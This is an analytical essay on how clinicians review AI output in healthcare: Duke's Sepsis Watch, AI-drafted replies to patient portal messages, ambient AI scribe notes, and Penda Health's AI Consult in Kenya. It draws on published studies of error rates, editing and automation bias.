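Duke University Hospital had already tried alerting frontline staff to deteriorating patients, but the alerts caused a lot of fatigue and didn't improve outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). When the hospital launched a new model, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018, it chose nurses on its rapid-response team, who care for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, to review its predictions first.

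The model estimates each emergency patient's risk every hour, and separate software checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital sees the patients as colored cards on a tablet or phone, black for those who meet the criteria and red for those at high risk. She reviews the chart for each black or red card and phones the attending physician in the emergency department. The patient moves to the treatment list only if the physician independently reviews the case and confirms that the patient needs sepsis treatment. The nurse then tracks whether the emergency staff complete the recommended steps at three and six hours, and writes a note for the physician who takes over on the ward.

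The physician still makes the decision, but a nurse has already read the chart, and the nurse's phone call makes the review harder to skip. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), one nurse said she shows that she has looked at the chart by mentioning the patient's symptoms and any tests or drugs already ordered.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a department with about 200 visits a day, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven more were at high risk. If the chart review and call took ten minutes per patient, the 21 patients would need three and a half hours of nursing time a day, plus follow-up and the physicians' time on the phone. Duke's nurses fitted this in around their other duties. A hospital without a rapid-response team would have to hire or reassign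 people, and one with Michigan's false-alarm rate would need many more. Paying dedicated physician reviewers, as some experiments have done, would cost more per hour.

The extra step can also take up the time the prediction was supposed to save. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. Nurses often waited for more information to appear in the chart before they felt confident enough to call. One nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a busy physician. A delay that long would cancel out the benefit of a lead as short as Emory's.

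Physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it gave no new information. Another said that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model was picking up clinicians' existing suspicions, as Epic's first version had. Some physicians thought the system would be more useful to trainees or in hospitals with less experience of sepsis.

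The nurses had limited power to press a disagreement. One said emergency physicians she barely knew would not take it well if she told them to start antibiotics, and thought it would be easier if she worked alongside them. Some physicians initially worried that they could face a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. That worry gives a physician a reason to agree with the nurse whatever the chart shows, and unnecessary antibiotics carry risks.

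It is hard to say how much Sepsis Watch helped patients. Nurses believed it improved detection and treatment. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* also credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but the percentages it cites, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the launch.

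## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

If a clinician sends an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message without reading it, the patient gets the software's advice under the clinician's name.

Patients write to their clinicians through patient portals, the websites and apps where they can also see their records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that portal messaging grew by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians spent 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, 37% of it outside working hours. Epic began piloting drafted replies in April 2023. Many US health systems have since rolled them out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence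 to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

### From the patient's question to the reply

Stanford Health Care was one of the first places to try AI-drafted replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the workflow there. When a patient's message arrived, a cheap language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own instructions for a more capable model, GPT-4, which wrote the draft from the message, the note from the last clinic visit and a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies.

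The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start a blank reply. She then edited the draft or wrote her own reply, and sent it. The software didn't draft replies to messages that weren't in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. A draft was available for 75% of the messages that clinicians answered.

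UC San Diego Health used the same Epic feature and added a disclosure. By default, replies stated that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an AI draft that contained this line before anyone had reviewed it. This matters in places like California, which exempts messages from its AI disclosure rule if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them.

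The Dutch hospital studied by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, in Groningen, went a little further by making review mandatory and preventing clinicians from sending a draft straight to the patient. An extra step like this prevents accidental sending, but a clinician in a hurry can presumably still open the draft and send it unread.

### Unused drafts and unchecked drafts

Leaving drafts unused wastes money and some reading time, and it can disappoint the people who bought the software. But an unused draft can't mislead a patient unless it influences what the clinician writes instead. A careful reviewer should also reject bad drafts.

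When a clinician sends a draft unchecked, only the patient is left to catch a mistake, and patients usually lack the training to do so. They may not know that software wrote the text. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot in which patients could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages.

Most studies of live use report how often clinicians choose the draft. Like a count of sign-offs, this rate is a poor measure of safety. A rate of 20% could mean that clinicians read every draft and kept the good ones, or that they sent a fifth of replies after barely reading the drafts.

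### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The most direct evidence on unchecked drafts comes from a simulation by Joshua Biro and co-workers, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Biro also led the study of errors in AI scribes' draft notes. His team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

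- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. More of them, 13 to 15 per draft, failed to fix the error adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The case of the child with ketoacidosis was at the top of that range, with only five physicians noticing the problem. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

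The difference between the two sets of figures shows that, for each faulty draft, between four and eight physicians edited the message but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited messages as reviewed would have counted these as reviewed.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe and 70% accurate, and 80% said the drafts reduced mental workload, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one error, at least 14 must have sent one and then rated the drafts safe. Clinicians' ratings are therefore a poor measure of a drafting tool's safety.

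Biro and co-workers suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine, a pattern also seen in experiments on automation bias. If so, the problem could be worse in a clinic where far fewer than four drafts in 18 contain a serious error.

The simulation may also overstate the problem. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them and nobody would come to harm. In a real clinic, a physician who knows that a child has diabetes might react differently to a message about vomiting. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. With so few physicians, the estimates are also imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 41% to 85%. And four errors can't represent everything that might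 go wrong in a draft. The simulation is good evidence that competent physicians can send dangerous drafts, but not of how often they do it at work.

### What clinicians did with real drafts

In most live pilots, clinicians used fewer than half of the drafts. The table covers Stanford, San Diego, Groningen and a large health system in New York City, which is the subject of *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

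| Site | Period | Clinicians | Replies started from the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% | No significant change |
| San Diego | From mid-2023 | 52 with drafts, 70 without | Not reported | Reading 21.8% longer; no significant change in replying |
| New York | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% | Turnaround 6.76% shorter |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% | No significant difference |

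The Stanford figure averages each clinician's own rate, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 500. If all replies count equally, clinicians started from only about 14% of the available drafts. Clinical pharmacists in primary care started from the draft 44% of the time, compared with 15% for the physicians and other prescribers they worked with.

Groningen's 58% greatly overstates how much clinicians used the drafts. Fewer than half of the replies that began from a draft shared more than about a tenth of their wording with it. By that measure, clinicians made real use of the draft in 227 of 919 replies, or 25%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the pattern of adjustments as a sign of safe use, but they compared wording and did not check the sent messages for errors. Physicians in Biro's study often changed a draft's wording but left the error in.

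The timings from Groningen show why the drafts saved so little time. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88. The time saved on typing roughly equalled the extra time spent reading. Clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, so the two sets of messages may not have been comparable. The San Diego study, which had a stronger design, found much the same.

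Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 of the volunteers' colleagues as a further comparison. Reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance, and replies became 17.9% longer.

In the group that got the drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians may have spent the extra time checking the drafts for invented content, which seems optimistic. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary pace, and two of the drafts reproduced in the paper have 103 and 160 words. Physicians may have read the rest after clicking the button to start a reply, when the log would count the time as replying, and not every message had a draft. Still, the figures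 fit quick skimming at least as well as careful checking.

Some physicians did check the drafts. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the first sentence, deleted the rest, and told the patient that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow. Another physician, who rated the drafts highly, worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

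A third clinician reported using the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and the replies didn't need to be so personal. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a clinician who doesn't know the patient is also less able to notice when a draft gets something about them wrong.

The drafts seemed to make the work feel easier. At Stanford, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and the average for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. But the pilot had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys. Those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. If the relief is real, some of it may come from not having to think of a first sentence, which is harmless, but some may come from thinking less about the content of the reply, which would be a problem.

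### How often drafts go out almost unchanged

Few data from live use show how often clinicians send AI drafts unedited. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by Afshar and co-workers in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Overall, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% later, after nurses had joined. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, between 7% and 15% of the drafts used went out nearly unchanged, far less than the 35% to 45% in Biro's simulation. Clinicians in practice can ignore a draft they dislike, but the simulation's basic task of reviewing and editing drafts had no option to start from a blank reply, which may explain part of the difference.

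In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover 35 studies of drafted replies published up to September 2025. They found low use in live pilots, a near-universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings. So in the deployments studied, unused drafts are common and drafts sent without edits appear to be fairly rare. It is much less clear how many edited messages still contain the software's errors.

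The New York system's software produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff who opened those messages had extra text to look at for no benefit. When staff did use drafts, turnaround was about 20 seconds faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, although review and editing might offset the gain. The hospital raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20% by refining the instructions to the model.

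Better models may raise it further. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with drafts a hospital produced using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025. Six clinicians, who didn't know which system had written each reply, rated replies to 51 messages. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for the newer models, and the clinicians expected Epic's drafts to take more effort to edit. The study didn't measure actual editing time or establish that the newer drafts were safe. If clinicians check better drafts less, some of any safety gain will disappear.

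### The editing that a draft leaves to do

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Dartmouth dataset of 146,000 conversations between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system from 2020 to 2024. A Dartmouth news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, misleadingly describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses. The researchers generated the drafts for the study, and no clinician sent them to patients. According to the paper, the hospital network's caution about adopting language models ruled out live use.

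About 144,000 of the conversations were training data. The tests used 600 real patient messages and 100 partly synthetic ones. For privacy reasons, the commercial models were tested only on the partly synthetic messages.

To estimate the editing work, the researchers compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A separate model matched the two sentence by sentence and produced two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. They combined the two for each reply into a single score:

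F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro given instructions about what clinicians usually cover, had an average precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.26. To turn its draft into the clinician's own reply, someone would have to delete about 80% of the draft and write 57% of the reply from scratch. The researchers interpret scores like this as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

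A low score doesn't always mean that a draft is bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians answer the same question differently, and many would probably send an acceptable draft even if they would have written something else. The score helps estimate how much work it would take to make a draft sound like a particular clinician, but not how much editing patient safety requires or how many minutes that editing takes.

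The team has not yet measured how long clinicians spend on replies, so the news release goes beyond the evidence when it says that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says this could happen when someone has to edit 75% of a message. He guesses that drafts will need less than 30% editing to help substantially, and the best models in the study fall well short of that.

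More worryingly, models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models instead offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

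That draft can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true, so a clinician who checks each sentence against the chart could still approve it. To see the problem, she has to think about what she would have asked without a draft, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Two of the four errors in Biro's simulation, those involving a blood clot and ketoacidosis, were of the same kind.

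### A rough count of unsafe messages

These findings can be combined into an estimate of how many unsafe messages reach patients:

E = N × u × p × m

Here N is the number of drafts available to clinicians who reply, u is the share they use, p is the share of drafts that would be unsafe to send unedited, and m is the share of unsafe drafts that clinicians fail to correct.

A figure for p comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4 by researchers at the health system Mass General Brigham. They judged 58% of the model's replies acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Hu and colleagues report that the study used 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients and that the unsafe replies posed a risk of severe harm or death.

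If clinicians received 100 drafts and used them at New York's rate of 19.4%, they would use about 19, of which 1.4 would be unsafe. If they missed 65% to 75% of those, as in Biro's simulation, between 0.9 and 1.0 unsafe messages would reach patients, or about one for every 20 drafts used. At Stanford's overall usage rate of 14%, about 0.7 unsafe messages would reach patients.

These numbers are only an illustration, because each one comes from a different group of clinicians, patients and messages. Clinicians probably discard many of the worst drafts, so the share of unsafe drafts among those they use should be lower than the 7% assumed in the multiplication. Cancer patients are also sicker than most people who write to a primary care clinic, and newer models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But an unsafe draft that reads well may be harder to catch than the average error in the simulation.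 The estimate could be several times too high or too low.

Applied to the 9,621 drafts in the Stanford pilot, that rate would imply roughly 60 to 75 unsafe messages in five weeks. The Stanford researchers measured use, time and well-being but did not check the messages for errors, so their results can't confirm or rule out that estimate. Clinicians also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, especially late in the evening, so the harm attributable to the drafts is the difference between the error rates with and without them. Neither the Stanford nor the San Diego pilot measured that difference.

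## AI-written visit notes

A clinician took part in the conversation that a visit note records, so she is in a good position to check an AI-drafted note, as long as she reads it while she still remembers what the patient said. With an AI-drafted reply, she may barely remember the patient.

### From the conversation to the signature

An ambient scribe produces a note in several steps, which O'Kane and colleagues describe:

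1. A microphone picks up the conversation between clinician and patient.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who is speaking.
3. A language model, sometimes with access to the patient's existing record, selects what seems relevant and writes a draft note.
4. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it and approves it.
5. The final note goes into the EHR.

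Both software steps can introduce errors. Speech recognition often mistranscribes or drops short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's yes or no to a question about a symptom. The language model then leaves out some of what was said, and products differ in what they omit. When several AI scribes processed the same encounter, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent.

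The AI's draft is usually ready soon after the visit, but the clinician may not read it until much later. According to Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, reviewing the draft during the consultation is rarely practical because the software hasn't finished and the clinician should be paying attention to the patient. The clinician therefore has to check the note afterward, from memory.

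Figures for the time between draft and signature are hard to find. The closest are from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Physicians there started rating their draft notes a median of 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and a quarter of the ratings began after more than 21 hours. They may have signed the notes earlier or later than they rated them. If they signed at about the same time, a physician who sees three patients an hour could have seen nearly a dozen others during the median delay.

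### Why omissions are harder to catch

An AI-drafted visit note can contain false statements or omit clinically relevant facts that came up in the visit. The clinician can look for false statements by going through the draft line by line and asking whether each one is true. To find an omission, she has to compare the draft with what came up in the visit, and she has only her memory of that unless the clinic has kept the recording or transcript. Products differ in how long they keep these, and O'Kane and colleagues favor automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence of what the draft left out.

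As a hypothetical example, a man sees his family physician on a Tuesday about back pain that runs down his left leg. She asks whether he has any numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine, because either could mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, which is an emergency. He shakes his head and mumbles a no. That evening she opens this draft:

> Two weeks of low back pain, radiating to the right leg. No fever. Plan: ibuprofen and physical therapy.

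The physician reads "right leg" in the draft, remembers examining the left one, and corrects it. But nothing there reminds her of the questions about numbness and urination. The note reads like a complete account of ordinary back pain, so she signs it.

On Saturday the man arrives at an emergency department unable to urinate. The emergency physician wants to know when the problem started, since delay before surgery can affect recovery. The family physician asked the right questions on Tuesday, but the note doesn't record them, so the emergency physician can't tell from it whether the man had no such symptoms then or was never asked.

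In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, reported that drafts left out symptoms patients had denied, and screening histories unless there was a positive finding. At UC Davis, the omissions that physicians rated as a serious risk included a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication.

O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content, and that drafts omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Only 16.7% of the omissions were classed as major, compared with 44% of the inventions. Major inventions therefore appeared in about 0.65% of note sentences, and major omissions affected about 0.58% of transcript sentences. These rates are close, but transcripts are normally much longer than notes. If a transcript has four times as many sentences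 as the note, major omissions would outnumber major inventions by more than three to one.

The UC Davis figure of omissions in 18% of drafts is probably too low, because the physicians rated notes on their own visits and couldn't report a missing detail that they had also forgotten.

Clinicians also leave things out when they write notes themselves. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant and invented material. However, RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that a Veterans Health Administration test of 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians found the AI notes consistently lower in quality. It is therefore unclear whether scribes have made omissions more common overall. But they do allow a physician to sign a note without thinking back over the visit, which she would have to do to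 write it herself.

### What a reviewer can check from the draft alone

A clinician who reads only the draft can catch an implausible dose, a misspelled drug or a plan that contradicts the diagnosis. With the chart open, the clinician can also compare the draft with test results, orders and the medication list. Neither check can recover information that is missing from both the draft and the chart.

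In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the discharge of newborns from intensive care. They analyzed 64 Reddit threads, most about discharge work and only seven about AI documentation or communication. They didn't observe any AI-assisted discharge of a newborn and couldn't verify the posts, so their conclusions about AI in that setting are hypotheses.

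One parent described a physician who proposed removing a baby's feeding tube, but the nurses successfully argued for one more day. The authors interpret this as a decision based on what the nurses had observed at the bedside. If those observations never reached the chart, an AI summary of the chart would omit them, and a physician checking the summary against the chart would find no discrepancy. To learn about them, she would have to ask the nurses or the parents.

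A real AI summary caused a similar problem for a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation. It was well written and listed the drugs the hospital had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The clinician needed that explanation most, because the medication record already listed the drugs.

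Links to sources make some of this checking easier. In a discussion of a tool that summarizes patients' records, several contributors valued the links from each statement to the note behind it. One clinician always read the summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time needed for the task, so a tool can save time even when its output is reviewed thoroughly. Links don't help much with omissions, though, because they only show the sources of statements that are in the summary.

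The clinician who signs a visit note was in the room, but Preston and colleagues point out that other staff later use the note without having heard the conversation. If the software turns "we might do a scan" into "scan planned", a scheduler has to find out whether the patient and physician agreed on one. Similarly, several Irvine clinicians reported that a diagnosis they had called possible appeared in the draft as definite.

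### How much clinicians change

At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They changed 9% of the words in the median note, as calculated by the AI scribe's vendor. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Clinicians elsewhere made larger changes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 62,811 note sections. On average, clinicians dropped 3.4 sentences per section, replaced 0.8 and inserted 2.6. They inserted an average of 40 words, with a standard deviation of 86, so a minority of heavily rewritten sections probably accounts for much of the total. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classed 84.5% of clinicians as moderate editors, who left 5.5% of sections unchanged. Another 13.5% edited heavily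 and probably restructured whole drafts.

Many of these edits required real attention. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits by 73 clinicians. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, while only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. A clinician who changes "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg" has evidently read that line. But the sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how carefully they read the others.

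The share of notes that physicians edit is also a poor measure of errors. The UC Davis physicians edited about 85% of notes, but they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. Although these were different samples of notes, the gap is large enough to suggest that many edits were matters of style or preference. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that clinicians in one emergency department added about eight words for every one they deleted. They may have been filling in omissions, or adding examination findings that the software couldn't capture because nobody had said them aloud.

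Edit rates also leave out drafts that clinicians never used. In the emergency network studied in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, and 13,400 of them led to a signed AI note. Some of the rest may have failed for technical reasons, and others may have produced drafts so poor that clinicians properly rejected them on review and wrote the notes themselves.

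### Completeness against speed

In online discussions, clinicians have described how they make these choices. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) is a netnography, a study of online communities through what their members write. It uses 2,267 passages about scribes from 162 Reddit threads, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The contributors were anonymous. The sample probably overstates how common problems are, because most of the search terms paired a product's name with a word such as "error" or "privacy".

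One contributor shortened overlong histories but preferred cutting surplus detail to missing something important. This is sensible, because the clinician can see surplus detail on the screen but would have to remember a missing fact, though it means reading a longer draft. Another saved time by accepting notes unedited, despite considering them worse than their own dictated notes. A third acknowledged that every note needs careful review but doesn't always get it.

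Pay also mattered. One contributor wrote that a payment model that puts productivity above everything else discourages proofreading. A physician paid by the visit earns nothing extra for noticing that a symptom is missing from the note. Preston and colleagues expect the promise of speed to have a similar effect even without a financial incentive, because careful checking starts to look like a delay in a process the organization bought to save time. Other contributors said they still read and corrected every note.

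Longer notes add to the pressure to skip review. O'Kane and colleagues found that several studies reporting less time spent on notes also reported longer notes, so clinicians in those studies must have spent less time per word. Much of that drop comes from typing they no longer had to do, but reading less could also contribute.

### Time saved and revisions counted

AI scribes appear to save clinicians a modest amount of time. TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* describes a multi-site study, co-led by researchers at Mass General Brigham, in which clinicians who used scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and completed about half an extra visit per week. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved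 the most time. Over a five-day week, 16 minutes a day adds up to 80 minutes, far more than half a visit usually takes, so on these figures clinics did not fill most of the saved time with extra patients.

A randomized comparison of two commercial scribes with usual care, cited by O'Kane and colleagues, found modest changes in time spent on notes, and only one of the products did better than usual care. Clinicians also often report feeling better. In *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) classed the results of 23 of 35 studies as mainly favorable and the other 12 as mixed, partly because the notes needed editing and raised concerns about accuracy. None of this establishes that clinicians checked the notes, and time saved by skipping review looks the same in an EHR log as any other time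 saved.

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to measuring quality. At an eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany, 27 junior physicians wrote 15,615 discharge letters. Their tool was a form of autocomplete rather than an ambient scribe. It used the patient's record to suggest how to continue a sentence in the letter's conclusion, and the physician accepted the suggestion with a keystroke or kept typing. A senior physician then had to approve every letter and could send it back for revision.

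The 11 physicians who chose to keep using the AI went from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the 16 who did not went from 41.8 to 44.4. The AI users' letters needed an average of 1.36 rounds of senior review before they adopted the AI and 1.26 afterward, with each approved letter counting as at least one round. The comparison group's average fell from 1.27 to 1.23. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant.

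The result is decent evidence that the tool didn't create much extra work for the senior physicians, but weaker evidence about accuracy. The physicians chose their own groups, and 13 of the 16 in the comparison group had tried the AI and given it up. Heilmeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of revisions doesn't directly measure whether a letter is correct. The tool's design may also have helped, because accepting one sentence at a time while writing makes checking much easier than opening a finished note hours later.

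### Telling good drafts from unchecked ones

Few revisions can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them closely. Let e be the share of drafts with an error that matters, and d the share of those drafts that the clinician corrects. The share of notes with a corrected error is then e × d, and the share signed with the error still in place is e × (1 − d). Two hypothetical clinics can have the same correction rate and very different notes:

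| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important error (e) | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those that clinicians correct (d) | 100% | 10% |
| Notes with a corrected error | 5% | 5% |
| Notes signed with the error still there | 0% | 45% |

At best, a log of edits identifies only the cases in the third row. If a note is unedited, the log doesn't show whether the physician met a legal duty to review AI-created records, such as the one in Texas.

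To tell the clinics apart, someone has to estimate e without relying on the clinician's edits. A hospital could keep the recordings and drafts from a random sample of visits, with the patients' consent. A reviewer who doesn't know what the clinician changed would compare each draft with its recording, list the errors and omissions, then check which ones remain in the signed note.

The reviewer should also look for errors the clinician introduced. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to classify clinicians' edits to AI-drafted hospital summaries, and tells the model that clinicians may add new errors or unsupported information, or make purely stylistic changes. In simulated consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), independent evaluators found no significant improvement in quality of care after physicians edited the AI's notes.

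A full audit would take a lot of work. At UC Davis, 5.3% of rated drafts contained an error that would pose a serious risk if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a hospital would have to compare about 940 drafts with their recordings to find 50 with serious errors.

Starting with the unedited notes would take less work. If the 143 unedited notes at UC Davis had serious errors as often as the rated drafts did, an audit would find about eight notes with one. It should find almost none if physicians had read those drafts and left them alone because they were sound. UC Davis plans to compare the vendor's edit figures with physicians' ratings. That comparison is useful, but it relies on the same memories as the original review.

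Error rates before and after review are hard to find for ambient scribes in routine care, though O'Kane and colleagues cite such rates for dictated notes. A British review of 27 papers found that evidence on scribes' risks was limited given how widely American clinicians have adopted the tools, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

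## A Kenyan clinic network where severe AI warnings had to be acknowledged

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, not physicians. Clinical officers study for three years and spend another year as supervised interns. They can then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. One clinical officer says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

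At Penda, a language model called AI Consult checks what the clinical officer types into the EHR and flags possible mistakes. She has to review each warning, but if she ignores it, her own plan goes ahead, as with a drug alert. Penda also logged whether the problem behind each severe warning was still there at the end of the visit, which is much better evidence of review than a count of clicks.

### Advice on request

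The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button in the EHR and chose what kind of feedback she wanted on the visit so far. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. That figure probably describes the end of 2024 or the clinics that used it most. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports, from system logs, that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with the rate rising from 4% to 47%.

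Clinicians tended to ask the tool about difficult cases and skip it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will use the tool too little under this design, since a clinician who is wrong without knowing it has no reason to ask. After clinicians said the original feedback was too long for a busy clinic, Penda added a one-paragraph summary. The summary soon accounted for 61% of requests, compared with 15% for the full version.

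For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the full version of the system's advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response.

The review also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of them. The physicians assessed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 666 visits, and the advice led to a full or partial fix in only 118 of those. Clinicians who checked the advice against the patient's facts should have been better at telling good advice from bad.

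The figure of 67 may overstate the problem, because in about a third of the harmful responses the model left out a critical possible diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, her final note would leave it out too, even if she had ignored the tool. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

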